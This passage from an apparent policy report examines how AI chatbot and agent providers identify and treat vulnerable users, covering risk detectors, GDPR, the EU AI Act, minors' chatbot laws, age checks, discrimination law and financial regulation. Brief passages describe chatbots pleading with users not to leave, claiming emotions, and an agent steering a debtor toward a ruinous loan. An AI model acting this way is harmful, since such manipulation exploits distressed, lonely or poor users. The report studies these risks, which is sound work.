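Moderation flags can even identify the wrong people. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults talk to role-play characters for a week on a platform the researchers built. They sorted them into four groups using questionnaires about depression, loneliness and social anxiety. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthiest group, compared with about 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. Most of the flagged exchanges involved violence or harassment, often as part of a story. A provider that restricted the users with the most flags would mainly have restricted people who enjoyed violent role-play.

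A provider can monitor the AI's replies instead of judging users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at Microsoft for eight risky behaviours by a chatbot, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human relationships, or asking the user to stay because it would be lonely. On test replies labelled by a person, about 86% of the detector's flags were correct, and it found 76% of the risky behaviour. For real Replika conversations, the researchers estimated from a small sample that about 76% of its flags were correct.

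They warn that a flag isn't evidence of harm to any user and that nobody should use it to judge a particular person. Flags are more useful for finding faults in the model. If a chatbot often pleads with people not to leave, the developer can train it to stop, which protects every user without a list of vulnerable ones. But this method can't show which user needs a human to call.

### Should users choose their own safeguards?

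Deng and colleagues argue that platforms should consider vulnerability but shouldn't assess it the way they check age. A platform can estimate someone's age without learning much else about them, but estimating vulnerability may require highly sensitive information about their mental health. The researchers therefore oppose lasting psychological profiles. They suggest, for example, letting users choose from a list of reasons for using the app at sign-up. If someone chose "getting through a hard time", the platform could show them fewer high-risk characters and more mentors and supportive friends, without recording a diagnosis.

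Their results give some support for adapting the characters. Mentors and supportive friends improved mood in all four groups, but the most distressed group felt slightly worse after talking to romantic characters, although that drop could be due to chance. A group with mild distress became less depressed during the week of use, then more depressed the week after. That group had only ten people, and the study had no comparison group that didn't use the characters. The researchers excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition and didn't test the sign-up question.

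The strongest argument for inference is that many people never disclose a problem, and some can't. People with psychosis or mania often don't realise they are ill, and chatbots behaved worst for those conditions in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues. A provider that relied only on users' choices would miss many of the people in the most danger.

The two positions overlap. Deng and colleagues object to giving users a lasting label, but they also want platforms to look for worrying patterns during conversations, such as repeated mentions of self-harm, and respond with support.

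A sensible compromise is to let inference trigger only responses that do little harm when the inference is wrong. If 1 in 12 flags is correct, a banner shown to twelve flagged people reaches one who may need it, and the other eleven can close it. Removing a payment tool would take something useful from all twelve. Before imposing a restriction this serious, the provider should normally ask the user or rely on a choice the user made when well.

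### Inferring vulnerability under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to process data about physical or mental health only under one of a short list of exceptions. An inference can count as health data even if it is uncertain. In a 2024 case about medicines sold online, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers' orders were health data even though the medicine might have been for someone else. A flag marked "possible mania" would almost certainly count as health data too.

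The most straightforward exception is explicit consent. A provider could seek it when the user signs up, since consent given during a crisis may not be valid. Another exception covers life-threatening emergencies, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and many distressed adults still can. National laws can add exceptions for a substantial public interest. The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR, has one for protecting the finances of people who are less able to protect themselves because of illness, injury or disability.

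Companies often cite their "legitimate interests" to justify handling ordinary data, but that justification isn't on the list. OpenAI relies on it to handle trusted contacts' names, email addresses and phone numbers, but a conclusion about the user's state of mind needs a stronger justification.

The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and the limits are stricter when the decision uses health data. Blocking someone's agent from paying her rent might be significant enough, but showing her a helpline banner is unlikely to be. Adding a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer can really change the decision.

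### How long a flag should last, and how to challenge it

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them. Deleting flags quickly also means fewer users are wrongly flagged at any given time. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy users each week and the errors are independent. After a year, about 41% of healthy users will have a false flag if flags never expire, compared with 1% if each flag expires after a week. In practice, the same people would tend to be flagged repeatedly, so fewer would be affected, but some of them would be restricted almost all the time.

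How long a flag or setting should last depends on the condition. A flag for a suicidal crisis might last a few days unless new signs appear, whereas a setting that someone with dementia has chosen could last months between reviews. OpenAI now keeps "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time but doesn't say how long. In its tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

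Users can't correct a mistake they don't know about. The GDPR lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and have errors corrected, but few people will think to ask. Trusted Contact handles this better, because ChatGPT tells users when it flags a conversation for human review. It also tells them that OpenAI may notify their contact and encourages them to reach out to that person themselves (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

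Challenging a vulnerability flag is harder than challenging an age estimate. A provider could ask for a doctor's letter, but that would take time, might cost money and would give the company more health data. For a mild restriction, the user's word should be enough. If the provider has blocked payments, a trained reviewer could talk to the user the same day and restore them unless there is a specific reason not to. Some people in crisis will say they are fine and get their tools back, which is a drawback of letting wrongly flagged users correct the mistake.

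## When does the law require different treatment, and when does it forbid it?

Nearly all the laws that require companies to restrict AI for a particular group protect children. Discrimination law may require a provider to offer disabled adults extra help, but it makes taking a feature away from them hard to justify. Few of these laws mention agents. Most cover either AI systems in general or chatbots, and an agent that holds a conversation can count as both.

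### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's 2024 AI Act protects adults as well as children by banning AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since February 2, 2025, and the maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

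Suppose an agent reads a man's email, finds that he is behind on his rent, and steers him towards a loan at a ruinous rate. The provider may have broken the law even if nobody there intended this, because the harmful effect is enough. Not having checked which users were poor is probably no defence. But the provider could comply by stopping the agent from pushing bad loans on anyone, so the law doesn't require it to identify poor users or take the agent away from them.

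The list of vulnerabilities is also short. A recently widowed woman who approves whatever her agent proposes isn't obviously covered, because grief is not a disability or an economic situation. She may have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which bans seriously harmful manipulation and deception whoever the target is.

Article 9(9) requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to consider whether their product is likely to harm under-18s and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. It doesn't require any particular restriction. High-risk uses include marking exams, screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, so an ordinary shopping agent usually wouldn't qualify. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses like exam marking and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such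 as toys.

### What chatbot laws restrict for children

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Some of its duties protect everyone, such as having a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

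New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, goes much further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. ChatGPT and most agents fit this definition. The exemptions cover customer service bots, tools for research, efficiency or technical help that can't respond on other topics, and systems that businesses use internally. A general-purpose agent can discuss anything, so it is unlikely to be exempt.

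With minors, the AI may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, flatter them, offer personal opinions, or imply a personal or professional relationship with them. It also may not ask unprompted questions about their feelings, encourage secrecy, or facilitate self-harm or disordered eating. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

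The limit on memory would probably affect agents most. The AI can't use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. If a 16-year-old tells her agent on Monday that she is allergic to nuts, the agent apparently can't consider the allergy when it orders her lunch on Wednesday. The same wording seems to stop ChatGPT from using OpenAI's safety summaries in later conversations with New York teenagers. The law has no exception for safety, although the attorney general could clarify the point in regulations.

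The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from using increasingly essential tools. New York already had a milder law for all users. Since November 2025, it has required operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and interrupt long sessions with notices (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, 2025).

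Australia regulates AI companions through industry codes that the regulator eSafety registered in September 2025. Since March 9, 2026, providers of companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit material, material promoting self-harm, or certain other kinds of material have had to check that users are adults before giving them access to that material. Companies that break the codes and ignore a direction to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The duty depends on what the chatbot can produce, so a provider can reduce it by blocking the material for everyone.

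The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. As introduced, it would require chatbot providers to verify every user's age and freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check. It has not become law and competes with several other bills. One is the SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed in June 2026 to regulate chatbot providers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. They conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

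| Law | When the duty applies | What it restricts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The system exploits a listed vulnerability, intentionally or not | Exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| California SB 243 (duties to minors) | The operator knows the user is a minor | Sexually explicit content; long sessions without reminders | At least $1,000 per violation |
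| New York's 2026 law | Until an age check shows the user is an adult | Human-like behaviour, flattery, personal memory and other features | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Australia's codes | The chatbot can produce restricted material | Minors' access to that material | Up to A$49.5 million |
| GUARD Act (bill, as introduced) | Always, with a check of every user | Minors' access to AI companions | Up to $100,000 per violation |

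### How a law can reward a company for not looking

California's extra duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users who are minors, and 30,000 of them gave their real age. The company owes the extra protections to those 30,000. If it installs an age predictor that catches 88% of the others, it identifies another 61,600 minors. It then arguably owes them the same protections, and any of them could sue if it made a mistake. If it doesn't install the predictor, it saves the cost and has fewer potential plaintiffs, but 70,000 minors go without the extra protections.

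American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so ignorance is not always a defence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that this applies only if a company both believes a fact is highly likely to be true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Merely deciding not to build an age predictor may not meet that test.

Many laws therefore use a broader trigger. According to Fox Rothschild, a US law firm, most companion laws protect minors when the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. If a girl asks for help with her eighth-grade homework every night, the company can't ignore that evidence of her age, but it may not have to investigate an account that gives no clues.

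Another solution is to require companies to find out users' ages. AB 1043, a California law due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires an app's developer to request the user's age band from the operating system or app store, and receiving it counts as actual knowledge. The age still comes from whoever set up the device, who may lie.

New York has reversed the incentive. Its law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor, which sounds like California's approach. But an operator can offer the prohibited features only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a covered minor, so a company that doesn't check ages must withhold them from everyone. Operators can take users' word for their age only if they say they are minors. The Business Council complained that the age checks in the earlier version contradicted the "actual knowledge"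 standard. The final wording still has this tension, but its practical effect is fairly clear.

Age checks fall mostly on adults. If 10% of users are minors, nine adults have to prove their age, or go without the features, for every minor the law is meant to protect. New York eases this burden by requiring operators to offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators also have to delete the information immediately after the check, with limited exceptions.

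A provider could avoid the checks by removing the features for everyone. Few adults would mind losing an AI that encourages them to keep secrets, but many would want to keep an agent that remembers their allergies. The UK's Children's Code, which governs how online services use children's data, similarly lets a service either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risks or give everyone the protections meant for children.

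The argument for mandatory age checks is that weaker systems leave gaps. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that people can use Google's Gemini without an account, so Google may not even have a stated age for them. She also expects minors to move to chatbots with weaker checks if companies' checks are inconsistent. In the same article, Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore, proposes making youth safety filters the default for all users. This would protect minors whom an age check misses, but if adults could turn the filters off, the provider would still need a way to stop teenagers from doing the same.

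### What Meta's agreement requires for AI

State attorneys general can sometimes bring a case without a chatbot law. Their case against Meta relied on state consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's privacy. The main settlement, in August 2026, covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas settled separately, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

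The main agreement appears to require very little of Meta's AI products. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes protections for under-18s on Instagram and Facebook, most of which must stay in place for 10 years. They include the time limits and night-time block, muted notifications during school hours, and an optional feed that Meta's recommendation systems don't personalise. Meta also has to block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The document lists no limits on Meta's AI characters, the Meta AI app or Muse.

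New Mexico did not join the national settlement with Meta, and won stronger protections by taking the company to trial. According to Gioino's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026), the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said these included a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, and regretted that the national settlement had no equivalent. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) also reports that the court's August order included protections involving AI chatbots.

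The national agreement could still affect AI features indirectly, because Meta will have to find out who its younger users are. Within a year, it must apply at least one age assurance method to every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states. If a new user hasn't been through a check after 14 days, Meta must treat them as a teenager, though some of the protections differ if they say they are an adult. Once Meta has classified a girl in California as a teenager on Instagram, it would struggle to argue that it doesn't know she is a minor when she talks to one of its AI characters there, so SB 243's extra duties could apply.

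EFF (2026), a US digital rights group, opposes the agreement and quotes its accuracy targets. Within a year, commercially available methods must misclassify no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults. For methods Meta develops itself, the limits are 14% and 7% in the first year, then 10% and 5%. These figures exclude minors who get around the check.

As EFF points out, Meta faces no limit on how many adults it may wrongly treat as minors. It only has to offer them an appeal and decide it in a timely manner. Judging by NIST's tests, a face check like Yoti's that passes only people it estimates to be 25 or older would probably meet both targets, so Meta could comply while sending most of its youngest adult users to another check.

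AI companies may face similar lawsuits. On the day of the Meta settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

### Do age checks violate free speech?

In the US, the First Amendment limits what a state can require, because an age check may discourage adults from reading or saying things they have a right to. But in the leading case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court in June 2025 upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors.

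The justices disagreed about how closely to examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, a state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. The Court voted six to three to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that Texas may keep this material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, argued for strict scrutiny because the law burdened speech that adults are entitled to see and did so based on the speech's content.

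The ruling supports age checks for a chatbot that writes pornography, but it offers much less support for checks on one that helps with homework and bills, because minors have a right to receive most of that speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. New York's limits on flattery and personal opinions therefore look more vulnerable to a challenge than its ban on sexually explicit output.

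A state could reply that it is regulating a product's design rather than speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming obsessed with a character on the platform. But the judge allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court resolved the question.

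The Supreme Court's next step on age checks was also inconclusive. In August 2025, it allowed Mississippi to enforce a law requiring age checks on social media while a lawsuit challenging it continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Limits on what an agent does should be easier to defend than limits on what it says. A law that stopped minors' agents from making purchases would mainly regulate conduct. But if the law required every adult to prove their age before they could talk to an agent, it would again face the free speech objection.

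### Discrimination against disabled and older adults

Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, including a free one. Its ban on age discrimination in services doesn't protect under-18s, so a minimum age of 18 for an agent raises no problem under that rule. An upper age limit would. A provider can treat older adults less favourably because of their age only if doing so is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". British courts generally ask four questions:

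1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a basic right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

Suppose a provider removes the payment tool from everyone over 75 to prevent fraud. That aim is important, and removing the tool would probably prevent some fraud. But the provider would struggle with the third question, because holding payments to new recipients for 24 hours would prevent much of the same fraud and let users keep the tool. The provider would also have to explain why the many people over 75 who pay their bills safely should lose the tool.

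The rules on disability are stricter. If a provider bans a woman because she has bipolar disorder, that is direct discrimination, which the provider can't justify. If it limits her spending because she made dozens of purchases during a manic episode, it is responding to a consequence of her disability and can try to justify the limit with the same four questions. It also has a defence if it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. This gives a company less reason to avoid finding out about a disability than California's standard does.

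Direct discrimination can also cover people who are wrongly believed to be disabled. The Court of Appeal accepted this in 2019 in an employment case, *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey*. If a classifier wrongly labels a man as bipolar and the provider closes his account because of the label, he might therefore have a claim. However, a condition usually counts as a disability only if it has lasted or is likely to last at least 12 months, or is likely to recur. Someone in severe distress for two weeks after a divorce would probably not be protected.

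The Act can also require different treatment. Service providers have to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and plan for these in advance. An optional spending cap could be a reasonable adjustment for someone with early dementia. A provider that imposed the same cap on everyone with dementia would need to justify doing so.

The Americans with Disabilities Act has similar rules for businesses open to the public. They can't use eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary, and safety requirements must be based on actual risks, not stereotypes or speculation. A business can exclude someone who poses a "direct threat", but it has to assess the individual, and in this part of the Act the threat must be to other people. A provider therefore can't rely on that exception to protect a user from himself. The Act also lets disabled people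 refuse an accommodation, so a provider that moved everyone with a diagnosis into a "safer" version of its agent would have a weak legal defense.

It is less certain that the Act applies to an AI agent at all, because American courts disagree about whether it covers online services with no connection to a physical place such as a shop. Individuals who sue under this part of the Act can get a court order to change the policy, but not damages.

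No general federal law bans age discrimination against American consumers, though some state laws may. In 2018, a California appeal court let a lawsuit proceed against the dating app Tinder for charging users over 30 more than younger ones. The court held that the company couldn't justify the higher price with a generalisation about older users' incomes. A provider that took the payment tool away from every Californian over 75 could face a similar claim, because it would rely on a generalisation about their judgement.

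## What must financial firms do for vulnerable customers who use AI?

UK financial firms must not discriminate against vulnerable customers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, also expects vulnerable customers to do as well as everyone else. A bank that switched off its AI assistant for every customer with a mental illness could breach that standard, because those customers would lose a service that others kept. US brokerage firms have a narrower power to delay a payment when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older or impaired customer.

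### The UK definition and the Consumer Duty

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), known as FG21/1, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take enough care. The FCA groups these circumstances into four drivers:

- health, such as a cognitive impairment;
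- life events, such as a bereavement or new caring responsibilities;
- resilience, meaning a low ability to cope with financial or emotional shocks;
- capability, such as poor literacy, numeracy or digital skills.

The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk and accepts that anyone can become vulnerable at any time, although its definition resembles the older lists of vulnerable groups. Whether a customer counts as vulnerable also depends partly on how the firm behaves. A customer with poor eyesight is at little risk if her bank's AI assistant reads its answers aloud, but at more risk if it shows the fee for a transfer only in small grey print.

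Firms must treat customers fairly, but they don't have to follow any particular suggestion in FG21/1. The Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023, sets a higher standard. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers in four areas: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) explains that, under the Consumer Duty, a firm's support has to meet vulnerable customers' needs without unreasonable barriers. The firm must also make sure it doesn't disadvantage these customers as a group. If one group does worse than another with the same product, the firm should act.

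Vulnerable customers may need extra help, a different channel or a person to talk to in order to get a good outcome. Someone who can't follow a chatbot's explanation of an overdraft may need to speak to staff. For someone with dyslexia, an assistant that reads out statements may be the best service the bank offers, and losing it would be a bad outcome.

The Duty also requires firms to include "appropriate friction", which can mean slowing customers down so that they have a chance to understand their options. Suppose a bank's agent finds a savings account with a better rate and can move a customer's money there with one tap. The bank could first show a screen explaining that she won't be able to withdraw the money for two years. This might help most if she is grieving and not thinking clearly, but the bank doesn't need to know that, because it can show the screen to everyone.

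Firms can also offer restrictions that customers choose. The FCA lists apps that block gambling payments as good practice. A bank that imposed such a block on everyone with bipolar disorder would find it much harder to show that it hadn't disadvantaged them.

The FCA can fine firms that breach the Duty. Customers can't sue over the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The FCA has said it won't write a separate rulebook for AI, according to The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026). In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on applying the Duty to AI.

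### Most vulnerable customers don't tell their bank

In 2024, the FCA examined how well firms were treating vulnerable customers. It surveyed 1,500 consumers, analysed questionnaires from 725 firms and asked some firms for more detail, according to the FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*. It decided to leave FG21/1 unchanged.

Only about four in ten vulnerable customers had told any financial firm about their circumstances, and only 19% felt that a provider had encouraged them to. A quarter felt uncomfortable explaining their situation, according to Actuarial Post's *Vulnerable customers urged to open up for the right support*. Of those who had told a provider, 74% agreed that it asked the right questions afterwards, and 58% said it made changes as a result. But some had to explain their circumstances repeatedly because the firm hadn't made suitable adjustments.

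Firms that deal with customers mainly online found it especially hard to spot signs of vulnerability or encourage people to disclose it. The FCA gives using AI to help identify these signs as an example of good practice, though such systems make the errors described earlier.

In the FCA's 2023/24 survey of wealth managers, 49% of stockbroking firms with retail clients identified no vulnerable customers. Since so many people meet the definition, these firms most likely weren't looking properly.

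New reporting rules will give firms less to gain from not knowing which customers are vulnerable. From January 1, 2027, firms must record two facts about vulnerability when a customer complains, according to the FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (2025). One is whether the firm has identified the customer as vulnerable, including through software that infers it without the customer saying anything. If this were the only measure, a firm that never checked for vulnerability could report almost no vulnerable complainants.

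Firms must also record whether a complaint was about, or resulted from, their failure to consider or respond to a customer's vulnerability, however that vulnerability was identified. If a bank's phone assistant keeps cutting off a customer with a stammer and he complains, the bank should count his complaint even if it had no record of the stammer. But the figures won't include customers who give up without complaining, and the FCA will generally publish individual results only for firms with at least 500 complaints.

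### What if most customers are vulnerable?

In April 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults online for The Payments Association, an industry body. It found that 59% were affected by at least one of the FCA's four drivers of vulnerability. Health affected 38%, resilience 32%, life events 23% and capability 3%. The FCA's own survey in October 2020, during the pandemic, found that 53% of adults had characteristics of vulnerability.

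Among vulnerable adults, 17% had left a banking or payment task incomplete because a digital or AI tool didn't work for them, compared with 5% of other adults. These figures imply that about 83% of the people who had this problem were vulnerable. The problem affected 10% of people with one driver of vulnerability, 18% with two, 37% with three and 42% with all four.

The survey doesn't show how many failures AI caused, because the question covered digital tools in general. Vulnerable adults used many of these tools more than other people, so they had more chances to experience a failure. Heavier use may also explain why adults under 35 reported the most failures (18%) and those aged 65 and over the fewest (6%). Because the survey was online, it missed people who can't use the internet, which is probably one reason so few respondents had low capability.

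With a base rate this high, "vulnerable" is too broad a group for a severe restriction. If banks removed the payment tool from the agents of everyone who met the definition, most adults would lose it, including a well-paid accountant who had just started caring for her mother. The high rate also strengthens the case for universal measures. In the earlier shopping example, where 2% of users were vulnerable, restricting everyone was best only if the gain was more than about 233 times the loss. If 59% were vulnerable, with equally accurate detection, that threshold would fall to about 3.3. The average gain would probably fall too, as with any looser definition.

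Support is easier to justify than restriction because it takes nothing away. Suppose 590 of a bank's 1,000 customers are vulnerable, and 42% of those 590 have told the bank. If the bank offers easy access to a staff member only to customers who have disclosed a vulnerability, it reaches 248 vulnerable customers and misses 342. Extending the offer to everyone would reach those 342, along with 410 customers who aren't vulnerable. That would be worthwhile if the average benefit to each of the 342 was more than about 1.2 times the cost of including each of the 410.

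Easier access to a person was also the improvement that vulnerable customers requested most often (39%), and 28% of other customers wanted it too.

Targeting stricter measures still makes sense if the bank bases them on a specific need rather than treating 59% of adults as one group. It could offer a second approver to a customer with early dementia. If a customer has recently lost money to a scam, the bank and the customer could agree to delay payments to new recipients.

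### Who is responsible for a customer's agent?

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have when using AI. From least to most delegation, they include an operator who uses AI as a tool, an approver who authorises actions an agent has prepared, and an observer who only monitors an agent acting within agreed limits. Mills concludes that the Consumer Duty works well while people make the decisions, but that firms will find it harder to show that customers understood and consented once agents prepare or take the actions.

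There is already some demand for such agents. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the review, 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations. 30% said the same of AI that would ask permission before each action, and 20% of AI that would act on its own within preset goals.

A bank remains responsible for an agent it offers to customers. UK rules also make named senior managers personally accountable for their parts of the business, and no firm that responded to the review wanted to change that. Responsibility is less clear when customers bring their own agents. The UK has no register of agent operators, no standard way for a customer to give an agent limited authority across financial services, and no clear rule about who pays when a third-party agent causes a loss. If an agent asks a bank to move money, the bank may be unable to tell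 whether the agent is acting for the customer.

Mills expects banks to respond by asking customers to confirm each step. This would catch some fraud, but it would remove much of the benefit for someone with severe fatigue who uses an agent because she can't manage those steps herself.

The Duty also applies only to firms the FCA regulates. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can influence a financial decision without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. About 26% of people trust such tools for financial advice, but only around two in five correctly identified how much protection they would have. A widow who asks both her bank's assistant and a general-purpose chatbot what to do with her pension may get the same wrong answer from each, but be able to seek compensation only for the bank's.

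Mills thinks agents could help people who lack the time, confidence or skill to manage their money, by checking prices and switching products within limits the customer sets, and he doesn't propose keeping vulnerable customers away from them. He worries that the people who could gain most may never get a good agent. In the survey, 45% of adults saw no benefit in using AI for everyday money management, and they tended to be older and have lower incomes. Better AI may also cost more. He therefore wants firms to design AI services that everyone can use, and to keep offering alternatives to people who need them.

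He also warns that companies could use AI to learn which prompts or obstacles work best on each customer. A customer who only monitors an agent may not notice this, but an independent agent could protect her by filtering out manipulative messages.

The survey also identified a smaller group, about 7% of adults, who had little confidence in their ability to use AI but tended to trust its answers. The review calls them "over reliant", and they may need more help with agents. These attitudes may be a better guide than the FCA's four drivers to who needs extra checks, but a bank would have to ask customers about them.

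Mills recommends that, within three to six months, the FCA review general-purpose AI tools that fall outside its remit. He also wants the FCA to develop a framework for identifying agents, limiting and revoking their authority, and deciding who is liable. He would prefer to build this into Open Finance, a planned system for sharing customers' data between firms, but acknowledges that agents may develop faster than Open Finance. He also suggests a free, public-interest AI service for financial guidance. The FCA's board and executives decide whether to adopt these recommendations.

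### How US brokerage firms can hold a transaction

American brokerage firms must follow rules made by FINRA, an industry regulator overseen by the US government. FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a firm place a temporary hold to protect a "specified adult" from financial exploitation. A specified adult is anyone aged 65 or over, or any younger adult whom the firm reasonably believes to have a mental or physical impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

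The rule text in FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) allows a firm to place a hold for a customer aged 65 or older only if the firm reasonably believes that someone has exploited the customer, is doing so, has tried to, or will try to.

A hold can initially last 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its internal review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court. The 30-day extension took effect in March 2022, when FINRA also allowed firms to hold securities trades as well as withdrawals. A hold can therefore last up to 55 business days, or about 11 weeks, which can cause serious trouble if the payment was genuine.

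FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* explains that the rule allows firms to place a hold but doesn't require them to. The rule applies only to brokerage firms, though some states have similar laws for banks.

Another rule, 4512, requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name and contact details of a trusted contact for each retail customer. The firm may call this adult if it suspects exploitation, or to check on matters such as the customer's health or whether someone else has legal authority to act for them. The role gives this person no power to trade or withdraw money. Customers can decline to name anyone and still open an account.

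Brokerage firms have to ask customers to name a trusted contact, and customers are usually well when asked. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is similar, but users have to set it up themselves. AI providers could copy brokerage firms by asking users to choose a contact when they first give an agent access to money.

FINRA's rules already matter for AI agents. Mills notes that the US investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents to trade for them.

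### Why lenders can't simply restrict older customers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating by age against applicants who are old enough to enter into a contract. Requiring users to be at least 18 before an agent can borrow money for them is therefore unlikely to be a problem in most states, but an upper age limit would be.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age, but not to count an age of 62 or over against an applicant. A lender that relies on human judgement may consider age only to assess something relevant to creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant's income will last until the loan is repaid. Lenders may also favour older applicants because of their age.

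A similar rule covers existing accounts. A credit card company can't close an account or change its terms because the customer has reached a certain age or retired, unless there is evidence that the customer can't or won't repay. If a company lets customers' AI agents spend on their credit cards, halving an agent's limit when the customer turns 75 could count as an unlawful change of terms. The company would face less legal risk if it offered a lower limit to everyone, or reduced the limit for customers of any age who had fallen behind on their payments.

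It is less clear whether the Act covers neutral rules that affect older people more. The Act covers only credit, so it doesn't stop a brokerage firm from placing a hold on a 79-year-old's withdrawal of their own savings.

### Example: an agent moves an older customer's savings

Suppose a 79-year-old widower tells his AI agent to send £38,000, nearly all his savings, to an account he has never paid before. Someone claiming to work in his bank's fraud department has told him that his money isn't safe where it is. He has started having memory problems but hasn't told the bank. In the American version of this example, the money is in a brokerage account.

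The table shows what existing rules allow or require at each stage.

| Stage | UK bank | US brokerage firm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Looks for signs of fraud and vulnerability | Needs a reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a specified adult |
| Pause | Can delay the payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to investigate | Can hold the withdrawal for 15 business days, or up to 55 with both extensions |
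| Contact | Must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons by the end of the next business day | Must notify everyone authorised to use the account and any trusted contact within two business days, except people it can't reach or suspects |
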